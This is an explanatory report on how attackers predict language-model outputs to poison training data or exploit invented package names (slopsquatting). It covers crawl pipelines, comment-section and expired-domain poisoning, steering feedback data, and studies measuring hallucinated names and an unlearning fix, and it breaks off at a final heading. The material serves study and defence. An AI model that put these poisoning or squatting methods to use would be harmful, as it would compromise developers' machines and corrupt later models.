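# Training-data poisoning that anticipates what language models will say

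## How web text becomes training data, and what an attacker can predict

A large language model is a program that predicts what text comes next, given the text so far. In the first and largest stage of building one, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts well across an enormous collection of text, the training corpus, most of which is copied from the public web. They then train the model further on smaller, more specific datasets for tasks such as answering questions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) explains this further training for readers outside computer science.

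Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to get text into a training corpus. Data poisoning means placing content in training data to change the behavior of a model trained on it. Some attackers first study what current models say, or which sources models and datasets rely on, and then put their content where people or software will pick it up: under the name of a software package that a model invented, on a page written for a question people are likely to ask a chatbot, or on an expired web domain that a published dataset still lists.

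### From a web page to a corpus

Much of the web text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies billions of pages and publishes each round as a crawl snapshot. OpenAI and Anthropic both name it as a source and also run their own crawlers. Commercial developers disclose little about how they then process the text. The Allen Institute for AI has published its data and code along with its models, so readers can trace the whole process from crawl to training data for its Olmo 3 family.

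For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from the end of 2024. Software first extracts each page's text, discarding menus, layout and code. The extracted text can differ a good deal from what a visitor sees, partly because Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that adverts loaded by script therefore never reach the extracted text, while most reader comments do.

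The Olmo team then applied rule-based filters, which dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. Next, it removed duplicates in three passes, starting with exact copies, then near copies, then long passages that recur across pages. Finally, it sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and decided how much to take from each, dropping the weakest pages and including the best ones up to seven times.

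| Point in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| In the 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After trimming of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty survived, but the odds for a particular new page are different, because the starting pile included documents in every language and many repeat crawls of the same sites. Of the distinct English documents left after deduplication, roughly a third reached the final mix. None of these steps checks whether a page is true or who controls it. Graf and colleagues also point out that the filters assess whole documents and were not designed to detect text that a stranger has added to somebody else's page.

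Training itself was fairly quick. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, including a short later stage on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of more carefully chosen data. Some of that data was also web text, so a good page could appear in training twice. Post-training took about nine more days. In this stage, developers use example answers, comparisons between answers and automatic rewards to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) describes the same sequence of steps for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model and lists deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods, but gives no counts.

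The wait between crawl and finished model varies far more than the training time. Olmo 3's last snapshot dates from about a year before its paper. Its copy of Wikipedia was from March 2023, so later edits could not have entered through that copy. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), published in April, describes a model trained on Common Crawl data up to October 2025, a gap of six months. The large commercial laboratories can be faster. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), crawling ran to about May 2026 and some other data arrived as late as August, for a model that went on sale in the European Union on 3 September. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists a crawling period for Claude Opus 5 that ends in July 2026, the month the model was released.

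These dates show when collection ended, but not how much of the newest text the developers used or at which stage, and outsiders cannot use either summary to look up a particular page. European law now requires such summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that tracks and grades them, has found 80 and lists 46 models that appear to need one but have none. It gives the GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 summaries a D+ for usefulness. So when someone alleges that a planted page was used to train a commercial model, usually only the developer could check.

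### Three routes, one of which changes a model

Planted content can do harm without entering a training corpus or changing the model. Suppose a model recommends a software package with a made-up name, and an attacker has registered that name in a package registry, a public store from which programmers install software by name. A programmer who follows the advice installs the attacker's code. Similarly, a model can send a user to a made-up web address that an attacker has bought.

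Attackers can also exploit retrieval. Many chatbots look up web pages while composing an answer, and a planted page can shape that answer as soon as the search system finds it. This doesn't change the model either. If the page disappears from the search results, it can't influence answers based on later searches.

In training, by contrast, the page enters a corpus, developers train a later model on that corpus, and the new model behaves differently even with search switched off. Taking the page down after that does not change the model.

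According to PPC Land, a marketing trade outlet, OpenAI's GPTBot crawler gathers text for training, while different software fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. OpenAI has a separate crawler for search. But PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* cites OpenAI's documentation as saying that if a site allows both GPTBot and the search crawler, the company may use one visit for both training and search. A website owner who finds OpenAI's crawler in the server logs therefore can't tell from the visit alone whether the text was used for training, search, or both.

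The evidence needed depends on the route. Download figures for a malicious package show that people or programs fetched it, but they are not evidence about training. A chatbot that repeats a planted claim and links to the planted page has very probably retrieved it. Finding the text in a training corpus proves exposure, though most investigators cannot do this. Even then, a model may train on a sentence without changing its behavior. Showing a training effect requires testing a model without search and, ideally, comparing it with an otherwise identical model whose corpus lacked the planted text. That comparison requires control of a training run. Academic groups can make it for small models, but commercial developers seldom publish such comparisons.

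### Why a model's output repeats

This preparation is useful only if an attacker can predict what a model will say. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. When one continuation holds most of the probability, repeating the question produces the same answer most of the time.

For example, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with the randomness left on. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. In a separate set of 2,150 answers from 43 models that anyone can download, 90% did.

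Schaeffer and colleagues point out that time makes models look more alike than most topics would, because it was among the least varied of the twelve they tried. They were criticizing *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which studied 25 models and argued that different systems give much the same answers to open-ended requests. That paper found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two answers to the same request look alike on this sort of measure even when their ideas differ, and that nobody had measured how much people vary on the same task. They leave open whether the broader convergence is real.

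The dispute hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only one exploitable answer that comes up often enough to be worth preparing for, even if other answers vary.

Language models often give the same wrong answers, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42% against an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that progress alone will not make errors less predictable. *Do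 Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a stronger pattern on legal questions, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model because the models made the same errors too often for voting to cancel them out.

Multiple choice exaggerates this overlap somewhat, because each question has only a few wrong answers. Package names aren't chosen from a fixed list, and there the overlap is smaller but still useful to an attacker. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five recent models from four companies. Together the models gave 2,282 distinct package names that did not exist at the time, 104 of which came from all five models.

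Churilov suggests two reasons why models make the same mistakes. Companies collect similar public text, so several models can learn the same mistake from a tutorial that refers to a package by an informal name. Models also extend naming conventions to cases the conventions do not cover, and could arrive at the same plausible name independently. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Kim and colleagues did not test whether training data is the cause either, so shared text is a reasonable but undemonstrated explanation. Newer models may also inherit habits from older ones. OpenAI discloses that it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write part of GPT-6 Astra's training data.

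### What attackers predict

The most direct case is a hallucinated name, which is a package, domain or repository name that a model presents as real although it does not exist at the time. Anyone who then registers the name controls what people find there when they follow the model's advice. The attacker is predicting that the model will give the same name again, and can test this with ordinary access to a chatbot.

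Other attackers predict what people will ask and publish pages that answer it. A new page competes with thousands of others on a well-covered subject, but it may have almost no competition on a newly coined term or a rumour that no newsroom has examined. Researchers call this lack of coverage a data void, and whoever fills it supplies most of what a search system can retrieve. The same page might later enter a training corpus, but that would need separate proof.

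An attacker can use a public list, or the habits of the people who assemble data, to predict which sources will go into a dataset, without knowing anything about model output. Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content afresh. Graf and colleagues summarise earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that an attacker could buy expired domains on such lists, or edit Wikipedia, which dataset makers are known to use.

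The last kind of prediction concerns answers that a user can lead a model to give. According to Anthropic's summary, chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training. According to OpenAI's, the company may use ChatGPT and Codex interactions, subject to privacy settings. A user who steers a model towards a chosen answer and then rates it highly might therefore influence later tuning without going through the web or any of the filters in the table above.

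Accounts of these attacks tend to mix different kinds of evidence. For each case, readers therefore need to know what someone predicted, who acted on the prediction (a criminal, a propagandist, a researcher in a closed test, or nobody), what the investigators measured, and whether anybody showed that training changed a model.

The prediction in Churilov's study was a set of invented package names. Within about six months, other people had registered roughly 1% of them, and at least one of the registered packages contained malware. Some of the registrants may have been defenders reserving names. Churilov measured the invented names and their registrations but did not test for a training effect.

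Graf and colleagues predicted that crawlers would collect text from public comment sections. They simulated the comments rather than posting any on live websites, and estimated that 0.13% of attempts would get text into a finished corpus. Separately, they trained small models on planted text in doses they chose. The models shifted towards the brands that the text favoured, though later tuning removed most of the shift in the larger ones.

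## Package names that code models invent

The two largest package registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. To install a package, a programmer types a command containing its name. An installer then downloads whatever the registry holds under exactly that name, along with any packages it depends on. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so one wrong name can be enough to run a stranger's code on the programmer's machine.

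If nobody has published a package under the name, the registry returns an error and nothing gets installed. The first person to claim the name can usually have it. As Churilov notes, anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither npm nor PyPI reviews first uploads. However, PyPI prohibits some names and treats certain spellings as the same name, and on npm an organisation can own a prefix under which nobody else may publish. By July 2026, people had registered about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI.

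Attackers exploited this openness long before language models existed. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a slight misspelling of a popular package and waits for people to mistype the name. Slopsquatting works the same way, except that the attacker registers a package name that a model has invented.

The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. Nesbitt (2025), in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls talking with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation about registries' error logs, which show what missing packages people have tried to install. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested the word, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on. It combines "AI slop" and "typosquatting", according to a UW–Madison seminar notice, *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks* (2025). Nesbitt credits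 the security researcher Bar Lanyado with documenting the attack in 2023.

Nesbitt's original post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, says of an invented package name that "a bad actor registers it maliciously". Malice is hard to establish in practice, because a registry's records show when someone registered a name but rarely why.

### The first large measurement

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first systematic count of invented package names. They tested three commercial GPT models from OpenAI and 13 open models that anyone could download. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025.

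Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, a language model wrote coding tasks based on the descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each programming language. Each model answered about 19,200 prompts per language, except for two models specialised in Python, which answered only the Python prompts. The total was 576,000 code samples.

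Code alone doesn't show which packages it needs, so the team collected package names in three ways. They looked for install commands in the model's answer, asked the same model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages would help with the original task. They then compared every name with lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

The models produced 2.23 million package names, counting repeats, and 19.7% of these were on neither list. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, at 3.59%, and the lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%. The models invented 205,474 distinct names.

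An attacker also needs to know whether a model will invent the same name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name recurred more than once in 58% of cases, including the 43% in which it came back all ten times. In 39% of cases it never came back.

The team got the 43% figure by repeating, word for word, prompts that had already produced a fake name, so it doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary question will produce a predictable fake. They also didn't test how often a name recurs when the prompt is reworded, which matters because two programmers with the same problem will rarely type the same sentence. Still, when a name comes back ten times out of ten, the model is giving it a high probability, not picking it by chance. This is why the team's attempts to restrict models to their most likely tokens did not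 reduce the problem.

Most of the names would be hard to guess without asking a model. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within one or two characters of a real package name, and almost half differed from the nearest one by six characters or more. A list of common misspellings would therefore miss most of them. Real JavaScript packages that a model had suggested to a Python programmer made up 8.7% of the names. Only 0.17% were packages that had once existed on PyPI and since disappeared, though the team had expected many more.

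The models also differed a good deal in the names they invented. Of these names, 81% were each given by only one model, even though the test included several models from the same families. An attacker who had studied one model in 2024 would have learned fairly little about the others.

### The same questions, put to newer models

In April 2026, Churilov reused these prompts unchanged to compare five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model answered each prompt once, giving 199,840 answers after five were lost. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, reports both the share of all package mentions that were invented, which is the measure Spracklen and colleagues used, and the share of answers containing at least one invented name.

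| Model | Invented, all package mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst on the first measure and best on the last. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and those responses contain no invented packages. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it may do better in normal use.

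All five models invent package names at rates between that of the best model of 2024 and the commercial average for that year. Two years of progress in coding had barely changed this error rate, at least in these models. The one big change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, now has a rate within the range of the commercial models. Python has also overtaken JavaScript as the language with more invented names. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming habits give a model more ways to form a plausible wrong name, but did not test this.

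The comparison across years is approximate. Both studies use the same unit, but they collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues asked each model to list the packages it needed, whereas Churilov extracted names from install commands and from the import statements in the code. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates.

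Both studies divided their prompts into an all-time set and a set about questions and packages that were popular in 2023. In 2024, every model tested on Python did worse on the 2023 set, and Spracklen and colleagues attributed this at least partly to the models' training data containing nothing about later events. A training cut-off can't easily explain why the models in Churilov's study still did worse on that set in 2026, when the packages were no longer new. For the Stack Overflow questions, 3.10% of package mentions were invented in the 2023 set, against 2.28% in the all-time set. For the model-written tasks, the rates were 5.44% and 4.79%. Perhaps the packages in the 2023 set are less well known and appear less often in the models' training data.

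### Why the published rates fell

Versions 1 to 3 of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, 4.62% to 6.10%, and a higher count of names shared by all five models, 127. These earlier figures are the ones other sources have repeated. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), an article on the website of the security company Secure.com, repeats the 127 and adds that 53 of the names were still unregistered. The programme entry for a talk that Churilov (2026) gave in October also uses the earlier data.

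The earlier versions compared names with package lists from 2025, which were out of date by the time the models answered. For version 4, Churilov looked up every candidate on the live registries, using two independent methods for each registry in two rounds on 7 and 8 November 2026. A name counted as absent only if both methods found nothing in both rounds.

A name missing in November may still have existed in April, so the paper also compares each existing package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. If the package already existed, the model had named something real; otherwise, it had invented a name that somebody later registered.

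These checks and a few related corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The largest group removed, 189 mentions, came from correct code that the earlier method had misread. In Python, a package's import name can differ from its name on PyPI. The image library Pillow, for example, is imported as PIL, so a model that writes "import PIL" has made no mistake. Another 51 mentions were of packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The remaining 12 were unresolved cases and a spelling variant.

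The same corrections cut the shared list from 127 names to 104. Churilov also reports that the old total was wrong, because the stored data give 139 names under the old method. Some errors probably remain. The table used to match import names to packages covers about 1,157 common cases, so rarer mismatches are still counted as inventions. The extraction also misses several ways of writing an install command, so some invented names may go uncounted.

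Counting rules make as much difference in other studies. In early tests, Lanyado measured hallucination rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7% for eight models writing Python. The average rises to 32.3% if the count wrongly includes modules that come with Python.

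Even the lower figure is about five times Churilov's. The improvement among open models seems to be confined to the strongest ones, and many people run smaller models on their own computers. In that eight-model study, nearly half of the packages named by one small Qwen model did not exist. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested an automatic checker that gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B up to two attempts per task. The model always passed within two attempts on routine data tasks, but failed 73% of the time on prompts designed to draw out invented names. Passing the 85 failures to a larger Llama model fixed only 14, which fits the pattern of related models making the same mistakes.

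### Names that every model gives

An attacker who registers one name that all five models invent can reach users of four companies' products. The 104 shared names are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in Churilov's data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names (42%), or about 26 mentions each. The other 2,178 names average fewer than two mentions each, so most invented names rarely recur, at least over this range of questions.

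More than half of the names that every model invented are one character away from a registered package. In 2024, near misspellings were a small minority, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the newer one covers only these shared names and registries have since grown. The newer figure still suggests that the most repeatable inventions look like ordinary typosquatting targets, which registries and security firms already watch for.

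An attacker cannot register all of the names. Four of the 16 shared npm names use a prefix that belongs to the Ember software project. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names on the earlier list open to registration, so the rules blocked most of the PyPI names. Socket, a company that checks packages for malware, found 12 of the npm names open. Adding the 41 and the 12 gives the figure of 53 now in circulation. Churilov has not produced a new total for the corrected list because PyPI did not say which 41 names were open.

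### An accidental publication

Publishing a list of invented names could help attackers as well as defenders. Spracklen and colleagues therefore gave their list only to verified researchers. Churilov meant to do the same, and on 29 April 2026 sent the shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket. The next day, the list was mistakenly added to the study's public code repository and an open archive.

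Churilov noticed on 23 July and removed the folder in August, but copies stayed in the repository's history and in the archive until 7 November. People downloaded the archive 20 times, and someone else's public copy of the repository still contains the list. The first two versions of the paper had also printed some of the names, 13 of which remain on the corrected list.

This accident created a natural experiment that a researcher would not have set up deliberately. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the exposed names more often than similar names that never became public. Churilov wrote down the comparison and the statistical test before checking any registry. The plan was in a private repository, so the only proof of that timing is Churilov's own records.

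| Invented names | Names | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|---|
| Published: the names shared by all five models | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Never published | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |
| All | 2,282 | 25 (1.1%) |

The overall rates are almost identical, but the two groups differ because the published names are the ones models give most often. The main test therefore compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by frequency and length. People had registered none of the 87 published names in that comparison and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

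This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.9 percentage points lower to 2.5 points higher for published names. A rise of 2.5 points would more than triple a registration rate of 1%. Churilov calculates that a study of this size could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%, so the test would probably have missed a doubling or tripling of the risk.

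It is also unclear how many people saw the leaked list. It had 20 downloads and one known copy, so we can't infer much from the result about what would happen if a security blog printed the names. The only published name that anyone has registered was one of the 13 printed in the paper, not one of the 91 that appeared only in the leaked list. A single registration is weak evidence, and that package contained no code.

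### What a registration proves

The people who registered those 25 names may not all be attackers, although it looks suspicious that they registered each name after a model had invented it. Models invent names that sound plausible, so besides defenders, the registrants may include programmers who chose a name for an honest project without having seen it in a model's answer.

Churilov could classify three of the 25. One had carried malware, and npm had replaced it with an empty placeholder. Another was a placeholder whose publisher described it as a name reservation, and the third was the empty package printed in the paper. Churilov did not open the files in the other 22 and draws no conclusion about their publishers' motives.

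The study compares invented names that were published with ones that were not, but it has no control group of equally plausible names that no model produced. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the 25 names would have been taken in the same six months anyway, so the 1% could be mostly the work of attackers or mostly coincidence.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that malicious packages had once used. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with its own placeholders before the models answered. The other ten were on PyPI, which had deleted the packages. Churilov calls these names natural targets because models still suggest them after the registries have removed the malware.

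That worry is reasonable for names that anyone can register again, but npm's placeholders keep their names from being reused, and Socket classed one such placeholder as impossible to exploit. Churilov does not say how many of the PyPI names are available to register. A malware history also does not show that the original attackers took the names from a model's output. They may have been relying on human typing errors, and models may make some of the same errors or have learned the names from text about the packages.

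Reports of live attacks use the word slopsquatting loosely. In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a campaign that installed remote-control and password-stealing software. The article's text is less definite than its headline, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company's researcher Paul McCarty as saying that the names "appear to" be slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker built many of the names by combining a few recurring terms with other words. None of these accounts shows a model suggesting any of the names.

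The evidence is somewhat better for PhantomRaven, an npm campaign that began in August 2025. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* counted 126 malicious packages with more than 86,000 installs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the attackers deliberately chose names that models invent. But the install total can't show how many victims got a package name from a model.

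It is a mistake to assume that a registered package name is safe. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as model inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest to a programmer who needs `tabula-py` to extract tables from PDF files. The `tabula` package formats plain-text tables, comes from an unrelated author and was last released in 2012. Nobody had planted a malicious package, but a check that the name exists would have approved the wrong one.

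Raj and Sahu ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Their checker raised 179 alarms over package names, about half of them for packages that were on PyPI. They describe these packages as squats and lookalikes, but the evidence is weak because the checker judged packages mainly by how many maintainers they had and whether they linked to a GitHub page. An old hobby project can fail both tests. At least one of the flagged names belongs to a Mozilla project.

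Defenders can check whether a package name is in the registry. If it is missing, the model was certainly wrong, but the installer will stop by itself anyway. If it is there, the check can't distinguish a sound package from an abandoned one or an attacker's. In their later article *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) call the belief that such checks are enough "a particularly dangerous misconception". Training methods that use a registry to label names as real have the same weakness.

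### How serious the threat is

Churilov argues that slopsquatting is still worthwhile for attackers. Uploading a package is free, and the model queries for the whole study cost about $1,160. Even the model with the lowest rate of invented names produced 605 different ones. Churilov also argues that once a malicious package is uploaded under a popular invented name, similar questions to models will keep leading victims to it.

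The numbers lend this some support. An average shared name came up about once in 7,700 answers. Spracklen and colleagues mention tens of millions of code completions a day. At ten million answers, one such name would appear about 1,300 times a day if real questions resemble the test prompts. They may not, because half of the prompts came from package descriptions and were meant to cover a wide range of subjects. Those prompts also produced more invented names than the questions people had actually asked. But even a rate ten times lower would be useful to a criminal.

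The 1% registration rate suggests the opposite. If registered names come up about as often as other invented names, multiplying the two rates gives roughly one package mention in 2,000 that leads to a package registered after the model invented its name. Public records tie only one of the 25 registrations to malware, which would lower the rate to one in 50,000, but this is a minimum because the 22 unopened packages could also contain malware. Attackers also showed no preference for the names that would reach the most people, even though they had six months and could have downloaded a list of the shared names.

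These two arguments are compatible because the first concerns what an attacker could do with little effort, and the second concerns what people did over one half-year. A low registration rate is reassuring about the present, but it doesn't limit the harm that a single well-chosen name could do, and an automated campaign could raise the rate within days. The August campaign put more than 700 packages on npm in 48 hours.

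The threat argument is weakest at its last step, from a model's suggestion to an installation, which neither study measured. Spracklen and colleagues decided against publishing test packages because they thought it would mislead people and waste the registry's resources, and Churilov registered nothing either. Lanyado's earlier test with the name huggingface-cli found that people do download a package whose name a model had invented, but how often this happens is unknown. A programmer who reads the package page first may notice a problem, while a coding agent that installs packages by itself may not. An agent that searches the web may find the right name before it installs anything, but Churilov did not test models with search.

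Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since the study, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which could invent package names at different rates. For the five models studied, the evidence indicates that attackers could exploit invented names with little effort, but that the names repeated most reliably are few enough for registries to block. Only one package has been confirmed as abusing a name in this sample.

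## How invented package names get back into training data

Researchers have described two ways an invented package name can get into the training data of later models. People and coding agents may copy the name into public text that crawlers collect. Developers may also train a model on its own answers and rely on a package registry to check which package names are right.

### An empty package and an Alibaba README

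The AI company Hugging Face has a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`. Python programmers get it by installing the package `huggingface_hub` with an extra option. In 2023, language models repeatedly generated instructions to install a package called `huggingface-cli`, which was not on PyPI.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado describes uploading an empty package named huggingface-cli. Because automated scanners download new packages, Lanyado also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners. In three months, the fake huggingface-cli drew more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado counted as "authentic". *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a figure of 15,000.

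Either number is large for an empty package that nobody advertised. But as the article points out, it is unclear how many of the downloads came from generated code. The real tool is called huggingface-cli, so a programmer could easily guess the wrong install command without asking a model.

The wrong command also got into public documentation. According to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024), the package dates from December 2023, and by February 2024 the README (the instructions page of a code repository) for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included instructions to install it. Lanyado found that several other large companies were using or recommending the package. GraphTranslator later removed the reference. Neither account establishes whether Alibaba's researchers took the command from a model, copied it from another page or guessed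 it.

The README matters more for training than the downloads do, because a download leaves no text for a crawler to collect. In this case, a well-known company's README presented the wrong package name as correct, and READMEs are normally a source of correct install commands in training data.

### A name that nobody planted

Copying went further with react-codeshift, although no attacker or researcher had planted that name. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traced it to a single upload on 17 October 2025 to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A language model had written the upload's 47 "agent skills", which are instruction files for coding agents, and apparently nobody had reviewed them. At least two of the files included instructions to download and run react-codeshift from npm, where no such package existed. The name looks like a blend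 of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for updating old code.

Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, was searching npm and GitHub for commands that run missing packages. The name appeared in 237 repositories by 14 January 2026, when Eriksen claimed it with an empty package. All of them traced back to the October upload. About 100 were forks (copies of the entire repository) with the file still in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated the instructions into Japanese. Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow" because no major project had picked up the name.

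The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day and 12 over the next five days. In Eriksen's experience, a placeholder that nobody needs gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, mostly from scanners and mirrors, and then none. Eriksen therefore concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the copied instructions. That is plausible, but download counts don't identify the downloader, so the later downloads could also have come from people running the command by hand or other researchers checking the name.

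In the Hugging Face case, the package came before the README, but the react-codeshift instructions circulated for three months before anyone owned the package. Whoever claimed the name first would have controlled what agents following those instructions ran.

### Has a later model learned either name?

Nobody has shown that invented package names have entered training data and affected a later model. The Lanyado and Eriksen cases show that invented names can enter public text and spread there, but that is only the first step towards a training effect. Neither Lanyado nor Eriksen tested whether the copied names affected a later model, or reported finding them in a training corpus.

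The remaining steps would be hard to demonstrate. Models were already giving both names before the copies existed, so a later model that repeats one may have learned it from a copied file or made the same mistake independently. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only through a controlled comparison of models trained with and without the copies.

Much of the text in the 237 repositories may also be removed before training. Developers who remove duplicates, as the Olmo 3 team did for web pages, would reduce most of the forks to a few documents. But the files give the name in a specific, unhedged instruction, and there may be very little other text about react-codeshift to contradict them. Nobody has measured the net effect.

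### Training a model with the registry as judge

The second route doesn't depend on crawlers. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, introduced adaptive unlearning, a way to make an already trained model invent fewer package names. The model writes its own training examples, and software marks the package names in them by looking them up in a fixed copy of PyPI's list. No person labels anything. The training runs in a loop:

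1. The model answers a set of 20 coding prompts. It then lists the packages its code requires and others that would be useful for the task.
2. Software looks up each name and labels it valid if it is on the list and invented if it is not.
3. Training makes the model more likely to give the valid names and less likely to give the invented ones. The surrounding text also goes into training, which keeps the rest of the model's behaviour stable.
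4. The model trains on the same batch of answers several times before it writes new ones.
5. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it. The new version asks for the same kind of code, so that the model does not merely learn to avoid mistakes on one exact wording.

In step 3, training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss, which has three parts:

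loss = 1.00 × L(valid names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(all other text)

For valid names and other text, L is the usual −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a token. This loss falls as *p* rises. For an invented name, L is −log σ(−β log(*p*/*p*₀)), where *p*₀ is the original model's probability, β controls the strength of the effect and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss falls as *p* drops below *p*₀, but more and more slowly. Training therefore has a strong effect on invented names the model is still likely to produce and a weaker effect once they are rare. With older methods, the effect doesn't weaken in this way, which can badly damage a model's other abilities.

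Spracklen and colleagues tried the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models and compared it with simpler methods. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of invented names, while partial model collapse trains a model on selected examples of its own output. The coding score in the table is the average over four standard tests.

| Method | Invented names, 7B model | Coding score, 7B | Invented names, 16B model | Coding score, 16B |
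|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 67.0% | 27.75% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 67.0% | 13.75% | 77.4% |
| Partial model collapse | 11.84% | 51.7% | 16.66% | 67.8% |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.56% | 68.6% | 6.13% | 73.2% |

Adaptive unlearning removed 88% of the smaller model's invented names without lowering its average coding score. The larger model's score fell by about four points, whereas gradient ascent halved that model's rate of invented names with almost no loss in score. Each part of the adaptive method seems to matter. In the smaller model, training only on the valid names or only on the invented ones left the rate at about 12%, and leaving out the repeated passes in step 4 left it at nearly 14%.

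The 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so the results show that the improvement carries over to new wording but not whether it carries over to new tasks. The starting rates were high because the team had chosen prompts that drew out many invented names.

Training the smaller model on package names also changed its answers to questions unrelated to packages, so the change was less contained than the word "surgical" in the paper's title suggests. The team measured how far the model's probabilities had moved from the original using KL divergence, a standard measure. The divergence was 1.42 for questions about packages, 0.99 for general instructions and 0.08 for ordinary code. The team did not report whether the unrelated answers got worse.

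### When someone registers the invented name

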